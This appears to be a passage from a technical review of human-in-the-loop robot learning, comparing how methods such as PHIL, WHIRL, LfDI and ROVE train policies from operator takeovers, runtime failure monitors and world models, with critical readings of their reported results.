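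The policy plans 30 actions at a time, which take the robot 1.5 seconds to carry out. It replans after every 10 actions, and the robot drops the remaining 20. Because the plans overlap, a mistake shows up in the preview 1 to 1.5 seconds before it would happen, as long as successive plans agree. By comparison, PPL's driving preview gives just over half a second of warning on average.

Unlike PPL's drawn path, PHIL's trails follow the policy's actual plan, but they don't show what will happen to the objects. If the trails close next to a carrot instead of around it, the operator has to notice that the gripper will miss.

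To take over, the operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller and steers the gripper by moving that hand. The policy keeps planning during the takeover, and the headset keeps displaying its plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. As soon as a plan looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes control. Without a preview, the operator would have to release the trigger to find out what the policy would do.

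### Pairs from the same state

Each plan displayed during a takeover becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is the 30 actions that the robot carried out starting at the same moment. The plan displayed when the operator lets go counts as accepted, so the program leaves it out.

Suppose a takeover lasts 45 steps and begins just as the policy makes a new plan. The policy plans at steps 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The operator accepts the last plan, so only the first four produce pairs. The preferred sequences in these pairs cover steps 0–29, 10–39, 20–49 and 30–59. The operator let go after step 44, so the third sequence ends with 5 actions chosen by the policy and the fourth with 15. If a takeover ends before the policy makes a new plan, it produces no pairs.

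With a preference horizon of 4, PPL would store 225 pairs of single actions from the same takeover, and 180 of them would be copies in forecast states that the robot never reached. PHIL's four pairs record only what the robot did in states it reached. But the operator took over before the error, so no pair shows what to do after such an error.

The plan that alarmed the operator is usually missing as well, because the policy made it before the takeover began. The program treats later plans as rejected if the operator was still holding the trigger. If the operator keeps holding it while the policy makes two good plans, the program marks the earlier one as bad.

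PHIL's training loss is

loss = average over demonstrations of ℓ(A)
  + λ × average over pairs of −log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]).

Here A is a sequence of actions, A⁺ is the executed correction, A⁻ is the rejected plan, and λ and β are positive constants. The term ℓ(A) is the policy's ordinary imitation loss, which is low for sequences the policy readily produces. It replaces the log probability in PPL's loss because log probabilities are hard to compute for a diffusion policy.

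PHIL clones the original demonstrations but, unlike PPL, not the corrections. Suppose β is 1 and ℓ is 0.5 for the correction and 0.4 for the rejected plan, so the preference loss is 0.74. Training can reduce this loss to 0.64 either by lowering the correction's ℓ to 0.3, which teaches the correction, or by raising the rejected plan's ℓ to 0.6, which only teaches the policy to avoid that plan.

### Results on four tasks

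The arm had to pick up a banana, fold a towel, cook a carrot, and open a drawer, put a lemon in it and close it. Cooking the carrot meant placing a pot on a stove, moving the carrot into it and closing the lid. Jiang and colleagues trained starting policies on 3, 6 or 9 demonstrations for the banana and 10, 20 or 30 for the other tasks. For each starting policy, they then collected five episodes with corrections made using the preview and five with corrections made without it. They tested each resulting policy in 25 runs.

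Averaged over all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, the diffusion policy succeeded in 30.0% of runs before any corrections, 44.0% after HG-DAgger and 70.3% after PHIL. X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, improved from 31.6% to 57.8% with HG-DAgger and to 76.9% with PHIL. The X-VLA averages exclude the banana task, which the model could already do almost perfectly.

PHIL's lead shrinks from 26 points over HG-DAgger to 19 over a method that learns to add a correction to each of the diffusion policy's actions, which averaged 51.0%. Both competitors learned from corrections made without the preview, so these leads combine the effects of the preview and the preference loss.

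To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues trained HG-DAgger and PHIL on both kinds of corrections, using the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. They also tried a mixture of two episodes with the preview and three without. The average in the last column weights each task equally.

| Training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
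| HG-DAgger | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| PHIL | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to HG-DAgger, which clones the corrections. Success rose on two tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on the fourth, for a total gain of three successes in 100 runs. When the preview was used with the preference loss, success rose on all four tasks, for a total gain of 23 successes in 100 runs. The preference loss helped only with the preview. Without it, PHIL did slightly worse than HG-DAgger.

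HG-DAgger did best on the mixed corrections, where it came within two points of PHIL's best result and beat it on the banana and the lemon. Mixed corrections show how to do the task and how to recover from an error, and cloning can use both. An operator who wants a good policy from five episodes might therefore do about as well by using the older training method and occasionally looking through the headset.

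The same mixture made PHIL's policies worse than the starting policy on three of the four tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the two kinds of episodes contradict each other, with backing away preferred in one and moving ahead in the other. The policy could then reduce its loss most easily by avoiding every rejected plan without learning what to do instead. Each figure comes from a single set of five episodes, so those particular episodes may also have contributed to the poor results.

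If the collapse is typical, it matters in practice, because nobody using a preview will catch every error in time. Three late episodes out of five were enough to spoil the training. Jiang and colleagues did not test how much harm a single late episode would do.

### Did the operators do less?

Jiang and colleagues say the preview spares the operator the mental effort of anticipating the robot's behaviour. But they report no takeover counts, operator times or workload ratings, and the equal number of correction episodes does not show that operators worked less. The operator also has to wear a headset and watch the trails for the whole episode.

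The paper's closest measure of human effort is the share of correction frames in the training data, which consist of demonstrations and corrections. This share was lower with the preview in 9 of 12 combinations of task and number of demonstrations, and averaged 18.5% instead of 19.6%. Since the demonstrations were the same with and without the preview, these shares imply about 7% fewer correction frames on average, with individual results ranging from 28% fewer to 17% more. This is much less than the savings Cai and colleagues reported for PPL in simulation.

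There is better evidence that PHIL needs fewer demonstrations. With the diffusion policy and only 10 demonstrations, it succeeded on 68% of towel runs, 52% of carrot runs and 40% of lemon runs. HG-DAgger reached 64%, 40% and 24% with 30 demonstrations. Recording 20 extra demonstrations of a three-stage task takes a lot of work. But the method that adds a correction to each action did better than PHIL on the carrot and the lemon when it had 30 demonstrations, at 72% and 48%, so the saving depends on which method PHIL would replace.

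The preview also led the trained robots to make fewer unnecessary recovery movements. Policies that learn from late takeovers often copy the recovery along with the task, so they back away or try again when nothing has gone wrong. In 120 successful episodes, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 unnecessary recoveries by policies trained using HG-DAgger without the preview, and 21 by policies trained using HG-DAgger with it. A robot that makes fewer of these movements finishes sooner and is easier to supervise, though the researchers measured neither effect.

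### A monitor that looks ahead

PHIL still requires a person to watch. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried to use a learned model to do the watching, extending Sirius with a method called model-based runtime monitoring. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts how the list will change after a given action. The policy works on the same lists, so it can choose an action from each list the dynamics model predicts. At each step, the program generates 200 possible futures of ten steps each.

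The monitor checks these futures in two ways. It alerts the operator if they differ too much from anything in the demonstrations, or if a classifier has predicted failure for at least five of the last ten states. The classifier learns from earlier takeovers, treating the states just before each one as failures, so collecting training examples never requires the robot to drop or break anything. After an alert, the operator starts watching and decides whether to step in.

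Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two real ones (packing coffee pods and assembling gears) over three rounds of work and retraining. In the last round, the robot and its operator together succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with the coffee pods and 82.9% with the gears. When ThriftyDAgger triggered the calls to the operator instead, the rates were 57.5% and 70.0%. ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tended to rise as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold triggered too many calls at the beginning and too few towards the end.

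The monitor made better use of the operator's help, but the comparison can't show that it needed less, because the researchers kept the number of interventions the same for every method. A person also had to watch the entire first round to provide examples for the classifier. The monitor's return on human effort was generally lower than the competing methods' in that round and higher afterwards.

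A separate test compared the monitor's warnings with the judgment of an operator who watched throughout. For the gears, the steps that both flagged made up 25.5% of the steps that either flagged, compared with 19.7% for ThriftyDAgger. At 25.5%, a monitor and an operator who each flagged 100 steps would agree on only about 41 of them. One person supervised each task, so the classifier learned what that person considered dangerous.

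Earlier monitors of this kind mostly handled one task at a time. The 2024 system Sirius-Fleet extended the approach to robot fleets that share one policy for many tasks. Its anomaly predictors use a visual world model, which is pretrained on large, varied data sets to predict what will follow from an action.

### Learning what a person would interrupt

Predicting human takeovers can also help the robot avoid situations that would require them. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot hand with 16 joints. In WHIRL (September 2026), the operator steers the arm with a small joystick-like device and the fingers with a glove, and presses a foot pedal to take over. The program records at every step whether the pedal is pressed.

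WHIRL begins with a policy cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations and keeps that policy fixed. A second policy learns by trial and error to make small changes to the first policy's actions. Random changes to 16 joints would usually ruin a grasp, so the second policy is limited to combinations of three coordinated movements of the whole hand.

Alongside the policy, the program trains a small world model. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end and how likely the operator is to be in control at the next step. Five copies of the part that predicts the next state show, by how much they disagree, how uncertain it is. The second policy then trains partly on the score

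score = expected reward − P(end) − 0.4 × P(takeover) − disagreement.

The reward is 10 for success and −0.01 for every other step. Suppose two actions differ only in their chance of a takeover, which is 5% for one and 55% for the other. The riskier action scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 lower, the same reduction as if its chance of success at that step were two percentage points lower. This penalty is mild, and the program gives the whole score less weight where the five copies disagree.

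RLIF also penalises takeovers, but through the reward, so the penalty spreads to earlier steps. Yin and colleagues keep predicted takeovers out of the value estimates because a takeover reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. This limits their method's foresight to what the model predicts, which is only one step, or a twentieth of a second, ahead. When the researchers tried longer forecasts for the hand, errors built up too quickly.

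The WHIRL experiments covered five tasks with a real robot arm and hand, and the finished policies ran without human takeovers. The baselines include the cloned policy alone and two versions that improve it by trial and error. One, ResFiT, learns without an operator, and the other, called residual RL, learns with takeovers but without a world model.

| Task | Cloned policy | ResFiT | Residual RL | WHIRL |
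|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open drawer, place object, close | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |
| Total | 70/130 | 95/130 | 93/130 | 122/130 |

WHIRL beat residual RL by 17 to 30 percentage points on each task. Takeovers alone did not improve the final policy, since ResFiT's total was just as high without them. They may have protected the hand during training, but they improved the policy only when combined with the world model. However, residual RL is the researchers' own version of the mechanism behind HIL-SERL and SiLRI, and the published programs might have done better.

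The evidence is weaker for the individual tasks. The one-sided p-values are 0.026 for each of the first two tasks, 0.008 for pick and place, 0.091 for the drawer and 0.078 for the three-stage task. Yin and colleagues did not correct these for five comparisons, and with the usual correction only pick and place would be statistically significant. They also trained each policy only once, so the results don't show how much performance might vary between training runs.

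### What the 84% measures

Yin and colleagues report that WHIRL reduced the operator's burden by up to 84%, measured by the intervention rate over the latest five episodes. The 84% reduction was on the drawer task, where the rate ended at 11.3% for residual RL and 1.8% for WHIRL. On the three picking tasks, the rate eventually fell to zero with or without the world model, but sooner with WHIRL.

That figure therefore covers only the last five training episodes of one task. A drawer episode lasts at most 450 steps, or 22.5 seconds. If all five ran to full length, the operator would have steered for a total of about 13 seconds with residual RL and 2 seconds with WHIRL. The paper doesn't report the total saving over the session, which could be larger or smaller. The operator had to be ready at the pedal throughout, so the time spent watching would fall only if training ended sooner.

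One operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running. To limit bias, the operator followed a fixed rule, taking over only if the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace or had dropped the object or lost its grip on it. This rule makes the labels more consistent but also simpler than a person's usual judgment. A program could check the workspace boundary without human help. The researchers acknowledge that they might need to recalibrate the system for an operator with a different sense of danger.

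The researchers tested which part of WHIRL reduced takeovers by removing parts of it on the LEGO and drawer tasks. The intervention rate took longer to fall when the policy didn't use the predicted takeovers but the rest of the world model remained, and longest when they removed the world model. On the drawer task, WHIRL at first needed more help than the reduced versions, probably because the world model had been trained on too few takeovers to predict them. The tests measured only interventions, so they don't show how much of the gain in success came from predicting takeovers and how much from the other forecasts.

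### World models that expect success

The world models behind WHIRL and Liu's monitor are small and learn from one robot at work. Much larger world models generate video of what a robot will see if it carries out a given series of actions. In principle, their predictions could let a gate like the one in *Reward-DAgger* call a person before a failure, but tests in 2026 suggest that these models are least reliable at predicting failures.

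In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then tested whether released world models could predict the outcomes. On one set of simulated tasks, a model called Cosmos Policy gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5, the midpoint of its scale. Its average value was 0.603 for the original sequences and 0.601 for the failed versions, so its values barely distinguished actions that worked from actions that failed.

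The video model Ctrl-World predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 65 of 71 failed attempts by a real robot arm to pick up a cup and put it down, even after extra training on successful attempts in the same scene. The researchers measured closeness with a program that compared the predicted images with recordings of a success and a failure. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because in a smaller test with 15 failing sequences, it classed 13 of the predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters did so for 8.

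*WALL-SS* (2026), the robot company X Square Robot's report on its own world model, gives a plausible explanation. People who record demonstrations usually keep the successful ones. If the object rises almost every time the gripper closes in these recordings, the model can learn that closing the gripper lifts objects. It will then show objects jumping into a gripper that never touched them.

The company therefore trains its model on takeovers too. In some of them, the operator lets the robot make its mistake, moves it back to roughly where it started and then performs the correct action. The model gets two outcomes from nearly the same state, much as PHIL gets two action sequences from a single state. But PHIL's rejected plan never runs, so a world model could not learn from PHIL's data what the mistake would have led to.

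Xu and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to repair the released models, training them further on altered sequences that had failed or succeeded. In the main simulated test, the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%, and three further training runs gave 30% to 43%. In two tests on the real arm, failures that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The arm had to fail 90 times during data collection, which is harmless when handling a cup but would be unsafe with a car.

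The repair also raised the share of successful sequences that the model rated as failures, from 31% to 38% in the simulated test. Suppose a gate called an operator whenever the model predicted failure, and 20 of 100 attempts were going to fail. Before the repair, the gate would call about 29 times and catch 4 failures. Afterwards, it would call about 44 times and catch 14. The operator would prevent more failures but do more work, and about two in three calls would still be false alarms.

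*WALL-SS* reports more encouraging results. When the company ran the same robot policy in its model and in the real world, the success rates matched well, and the model ranked different versions of the policy in the right order. However, the company was evaluating its own model, and agreement on success rates does not guarantee that a model can predict when a robot will fail.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether world models reproduce the stage at which policies fail, such as grasping or placing. They ran five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, first in the simulator and then inside seven world models, and compared how often the policies failed at each stage of each task. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model reproduced the differences between policies perfectly. The model that best tracked overall success had a correlation of 0.60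 for success but only 0.05 for the stage of failure. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the gap.

The models were also poor at predicting when a small change in the scene would make a policy fail, and a gate would depend on those predictions. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded far more often in one scene than in the other. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

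These studies did not include WHIRL or the monitor by Liu and colleagues, whose smaller models learn directly from takeovers and may recognise familiar problems better. But a takeover usually ends the attempt before it is clear whether the robot would have failed. A model trained on such data can learn when an operator became worried, but rarely whether the operator was right.

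## What does a takeover reveal about the moments before it?

A takeover shows when a person became worried, but the mistake that worried them usually came earlier. If training attributes the mistake to the wrong moment, the policy repeats it and the person has to correct it again.

People are late for several reasons. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* lists distraction, small errors that become visible only once they add up, and growing trust, since the supervisor of a good policy may wait to see whether it recovers by itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that people take over when progress stalls, describe a delay that has little to do with attention. Their simulated supervisor compares the value V of the current state with its value k steps earlier:

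chance of a takeover = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here δ is the least progress the supervisor accepts, and α is larger than β. Under this rule, even a supervisor who reacted instantly would take over late, because a stall takes several steps to show. The theory in *RLIF* (2023) and in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) omits such delays and makes a takeover depend only on the current state and action, although the second paper's experiments include reaction delay.

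Late corrections are less useful for training. In one test in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, a simulated expert supervised a simulated humanoid robot and stepped in after short, average or long delays. HG-DAgger then trained on equal amounts of data from each. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. The robot's runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

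### One late takeover

Suppose a car keeps to its lane until step 20, when its policy starts steering slightly towards the verge. At step 32, when one wheel is on the grass, the driver takes over and steers until step 46. At ten steps a second, the takeover comes 1.2 seconds after the first mistake, and the policy has chosen 12 wrong actions, at steps 20 to 31.

HG-DAgger stores only steps 32 to 46, which show how to get off the grass but not how to avoid it. PPL's pairs don't show this either, because their forecast states lie beyond the takeover. RLIF gives step 31 a penalty of −1, and temporal-difference learning propagates it to earlier steps. If the car always drove this way and γ = 0.9, step 20 would have a value of −0.9¹¹ ≈ −0.31, and step 19, where nothing was wrong yet, would have a value of −0.28. These values don't clearly distinguish the two steps until the policy has tried something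 better at step 20.

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, directly labels the steps before a takeover. As Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, EIL divides a drive into good and bad states. States are good while the machine drives without interruption. Bad states begin shortly before a takeover and end shortly before the person hands back control. Most of the takeover counts as bad because the car can still be in a bad position, such as on the roadside verge, even when the person is driving correctly.

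EIL learns a cost for each state and action from these labels, then trains the policy to keep the cost low and copy the expert's actions. The method assumes that people who don't intervene are satisfied, and that dissatisfied people intervene almost at once. With a window of five steps, EIL would mark steps 27 to 31 as bad but steps 20 to 26 as good, so training would encourage the policy to start drifting.

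### Marking the last ten steps

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar window to train vision-language-action models. Its method, Action Preference Optimization, marks the K = 10 steps before each takeover as undesirable and treats demonstrations, corrections and the robot's other steps as desirable.

The method doesn't need preference pairs, which suits a robot that can't return to the same state to try a second action. It compares the policy with a copy saved at the start of the training round, π_ref:

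r = log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)
loss = −λ_D σ(r − z) for a desirable action
loss = −λ_U σ(z − r) for an undesirable action.

The number z measures how far the whole policy has moved from the copy. If z is 0.1 and training has doubled an action's probability, r is 0.69. The loss is then −0.64λ_D if the action was desirable and −0.36λ_U if it was undesirable, and the increase in probability lowers the loss only in the first case.

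These models choose each movement from a list of discrete tokens, and the token probabilities don't show how far off a wrong choice is. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for this. Xia and colleagues base them on the distance between the policy's current action and the recorded one. A desirable action gets more weight if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight if the policy is still close to it.

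They first fine-tuned OpenVLA, a pretrained model, on demonstrations of four simulated tasks, then collected 50 attempts with takeovers per task. Their method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%, while further DAgger-style cloning gave 39% and Sirius 39.5%. More than half of the improvement came from making coffee, where success rose from 44% to 60%. A version with the same kind of loss but without the distance weights reached 43.5%, so the weights contributed at least as much as the labels.

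On a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, Action Preference Optimization raised success from 65% to 85% after 20 attempts with takeovers, while DAgger stayed at 65%. When the researchers moved the stick, training raised success from 25% to 55%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Cloning also made the DAgger policy forget some of what it had learned. After training on altered versions of three simulated tasks, its success on the original versions fell from 39% to 31%, while success with Action Preference Optimization rose to 45%.

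All these results use the same K. The operators controlled the real arm at 20 steps a second, so ten steps take half a second. The table shows how windows of different lengths would apply to the drifting car. Sirius gives the steps in its window no weight, and the other methods treat them as bad.

| Window | Method | Steps in the window | Wrong steps missed | Good steps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
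| 5 | EIL, short window | 27–31 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | Action Preference Optimization | 22–31 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | Sirius | 17–31 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | EIL, long window | 2–31 | 0 | 18 |

A 10-step window is nearly right, but it misses the two steps where the drift begins, so they get the same label as an expert's demonstration. A 12-step window would fit this takeover exactly, but it would fit the next one badly if that driver reacted after 4 steps or 25. PACT avoids a fixed length by searching for a fall in estimated progress, but a drifting car wouldn't show one.

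### Asking how late the takeover was

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps before each takeover, and both did poorly. The 5-step window missed earlier mistakes, as in the example, while the 30-step window penalised harmless steps as heavily as real mistakes. The researchers therefore left those 30 steps unlabelled when they compared EIL with other methods.

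Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the supervisor to rate each takeover from 1 to 4:

- 1: the machine made a minor mistake.
- 2: it made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
- 3: it would have crashed unless somebody acted immediately.
- 4: it had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent it.

The program then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided its rating is at least as high. The condition is necessary because a relaxed supervisor may let a swerve pass that is worse than the wobble that made a nervous one take over. If C₁ and C₂ are the total learned costs of two stretches, the model gives the first a probability of

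e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

of being the worse one. With totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88.

Many comparisons together can identify the wrong step, although no single one can. In the example, the stretch from step 2 to step 31 should have a higher cost than a quiet one. Steps 2 to 19 are ordinary lane-keeping, which also occurs in quiet stretches, so the extra cost has to come from steps 20 to 31. The program also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of the noise. Without this noise training, 99% of test drives on the highway ended early.

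People supervised the car in three simulated settings, but the paper doesn't include the number of supervisors. A drive ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. For the preference queries in the last row, the supervisor compared at least as many pairs of recorded drives as there were takeovers.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed / ended early | Intersection: completed / ended early |
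|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% / 24% | 51% / 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% / 36% | 52% / 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% / 30% | 48% / 44% |
| Preference queries | 513 | 83% | 65% / 32% | 51% / 46% |

LfDI's advantage was large only on the highway, where it had more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from. At the intersection it made the car safer but no better at completing the turn, partly because other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road. Some takeovers were late on purpose, because the researchers gave supervisors a target tolerance that rose as the policy improved, but they saw plenty of unplanned delays too.

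LfDI assumes that supervisors know afterwards how late they took over, and that they drive faultlessly during a takeover. Replacing the supervisor's own rating with the target tolerance raised the share of highway drives that ended early from 34% to 58%. The method therefore needs an extra judgement for every takeover, although the supervisor can give it after the session.

### Moving the correction back

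Drivers of ordinary cars won't rate their own takeovers. Schwager and colleagues instead estimate the delay from the takeover's length. Their system adjusts the speed of a cruise control that plans ahead from map data. When a driver presses a pedal, the program stretches the recorded speeds backwards along the road:

d′ = d − 0.5 × (d_end − d).

Here d is a position during the takeover and d_end is the position where the takeover ended. The start moves back by half the takeover's length, but by no more than three seconds of driving. Because drivers also tend to overreact, the program then averages the result with the speed it originally planned.

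For the drifting car at constant speed, this rule would move the start of the 14-step takeover back 7 steps, to step 25, which is still 5 steps too late. The rule assumes that slow reactions lead to long takeovers, but a driver may react late and still correct the problem quickly.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre rural route in a moving simulator, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. The share of driving time spent intervening fell from 55% to 23%, and pedal use fell from 22% to 12% of the time. Most of the reduction in interventions came from fewer changes to the set speed, which the program simply remembered. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the learned speeds. Everyone used the systems in the same order, and no group tried a version without the backward shift, so the study can't show whether the shift helped.

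### Comparing behaviour before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, asked what information the moments before and after a takeover contain. They used 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. They built preference pairs from these corrections in four ways and trained a value function on each set.

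Two sets of comparisons come from after the takeover, where the person's path should be better than the one the robot had planned. One compares the whole paths, and the other compares them at 30 matched points. The other two sets come from before the takeover. One assumes that each state was better than the next until the person stepped in. The other assumes that the states improved up to some peak and then got worse, and the program estimates where the peak was while it learns the values.

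For the drifting car, assuming steady decline gives 32 pairs between step 0 and step 32. Twenty are wrong or arbitrary, because nothing had gone wrong before step 20. If its peak were at step 20, the peak version could in principle get every pair right.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested the values on two tasks. In the first, a program had to infer which of about 2,500 spots the person wanted the object in. The table gives the divergence between its answer and the true location (0 is perfect). In the second, another program had to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

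| Pairs | Divergence from the true goal | Average error in timing |
|---|---|---|
| After, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After, 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before, peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was the best guide to what people wanted, and the steps before it to when they would act. Combining the two best versions gave good results on both tasks, including for people whose corrections the program had not seen in training. The combination also did better than an adaptation of *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which learns from the moments when people leave the robot alone as well as from their corrections.

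The peak version was less accurate than the steady-decline version even though its assumption is more realistic, perhaps because it had too much to estimate at once. Comparing only neighbouring steps also worked better than comparing every earlier step with every later one, which suggests that a takeover gives more information about local changes than about the whole attempt.

Every recording in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the program only had to predict when a person would step in. A gate must also predict whether a person will step in at all. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a robot with the learned values, so it is unknown whether these values would reduce takeovers.

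### Steering a policy without retraining it

The timing of the error matters less if every comparison starts once the person has taken over. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes each run of ten consecutive actions by the person, has the policy generate ten actions from the same starting state, and treats the person's actions as better. PHIL gets similar pairs from plans that the operator rejects as they appear, whereas *PreferenceFlow* can generate the policy's actions later. In the car example, the takeover from step 32 to step 46 would give six pairs, starting at steps 32 to 37.

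A small network learns a score F from these pairs, and the policy itself stays frozen. As the policy turns random noise into an action, PreferenceFlow adds a push towards a higher score at each step:

new a = a + δ × (v + λ × slope of F).

Here v is the policy's own adjustment, δ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the push. Two further training terms prevent the slope from becoming too steep and keep it close to zero near actions from ordinary demonstrations, where the policy needs no help.

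A real robot arm had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. For each task, Tang and colleagues collected 50 attempts with two to five seconds of human control in each, or at most about four minutes in total. Success over 200 trials rose from 69% to 90.5%. With only ten attempts per task, it reached 78.5%. Without the two extra terms, the push either made the robot unstable or, when weak enough to be safe, gave no improvement. With randomly reversed labels, success fell to 63.5%, lower than with the frozen policy.

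Retraining the whole policy to copy the takeovers succeeded 84.5% of the time, 12 fewer successes in 200 trials than PreferenceFlow. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 if the trials were independent). PreferenceFlow's clearer advantage is that it leaves the large model unchanged.

Tang and colleagues assume that the person's actions are better than those the robot would have taken from the same state. They acknowledge that the policy must first reach a state from which a local correction can finish the task, such as when a plug stops just beside its socket. The pairs would again teach the car to recover from the grass without correcting the error at step 20.

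### When the correction itself is poor

Copying a takeover, or preferring it to the robot's plan, works only if the person acts well. This is hard with a humanoid robot because the operator has to match their whole body and both hands to the robot's pose. *ROVE*, a 2026 paper from XPENG Robotics, reports that even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back at first. It therefore divides an episode with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, a period when the operator adapts, and the recovery.

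Each step subtracts 1 point until the task succeeds, and a penalty of 500 falls at the end of the adaptation stage. Suppose the driver in the example fumbles from step 32 to step 36 and the task succeeds at step 46. With the penalty at step 37, the total from step 36 onwards is −509, and from step 38 onwards it is −8. The penalty therefore lowers the totals for the driver's fumbling as well as for the robot's mistake.

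These totals don't locate the error, since the total from step 0, −545, is even lower than the −514 from step 31. The value function has to find it by comparing episodes. Other drives pass through states like those before step 20 and end well, while few recover easily from the grass. To keep bad episodes from dragging down the value of a promising state, ROVE weights better outcomes more heavily:

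loss = w × (outcome − V)², with w = τ if the outcome is above V and 1 − τ if it is below.

If a state has led equally often to totals of −100 and −600, the ordinary average is −350, but with τ = 0.9 the value is −150. The policy then learns to favour actions that raise the value, whether they came from the robot or the operator. The method assumes that operators sometimes act well and that the data contain enough good recoveries to recognise.

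Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every takeover in full, did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot it trained often hesitated as the operators had.

The paper also reports a test with the penalty moved to the start of the takeover, in which whiteboard success dropped to 50%. But that version also looked 50 steps ahead instead of 16, which alone had lowered success from 80% to 65%. The penalty's timing therefore accounts for the other 15 points, or three of the 20 trials, which is weak evidence.

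Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, look for poor corrections in a different way. Their method, SiLRI, estimates from past takeovers how much people's actions vary in each state. The policy trains on

loss = [−Q(s,a) + λ(s) × |a − â|²] / (λ(s) + 1),

where a is the policy's action, â is the average human action and Q is the learned value. The weight λ(s) grows whenever the squared distance exceeds 6σ + 0.1, where σ is the spread of the human actions. If people agree closely and σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.4. If they differ and σ is 0.3, the limit is 1.9, and the policy is freer to follow its own values.

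When a real robot arm had to hang a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test trials, HG-DAgger in about half and HIL-SERL in none. HG-DAgger learned faster at first but got worse as clumsy corrections accumulated. In another test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a robot to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's results differed much more between the two operators. One run per operator is too few to show how either method depends on skill.

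Like BEE, SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, so it would copy a shared bad habit. It also has no special label for the steps before a takeover. If a rescue succeeds, the mistake that made it necessary is also credited with the reward, as in HIL-SERL.

Zhao and colleagues also gave their operators a written procedure for when to intervene, because correcting every minor mistake had made policies too dependent on help. Operators who follow such a rule deliberately wait before taking over. This gives the robot more practice, but it makes the time of a takeover a less reliable sign of when the mistake happened.

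## Is training still safe when people watch less?

A person who watches throughout training can stop an error that no program predicted. Robot-gated training removes that protection for most of the session, so an accident can also happen because the detector misses the danger or because the person responds too late to its alert.

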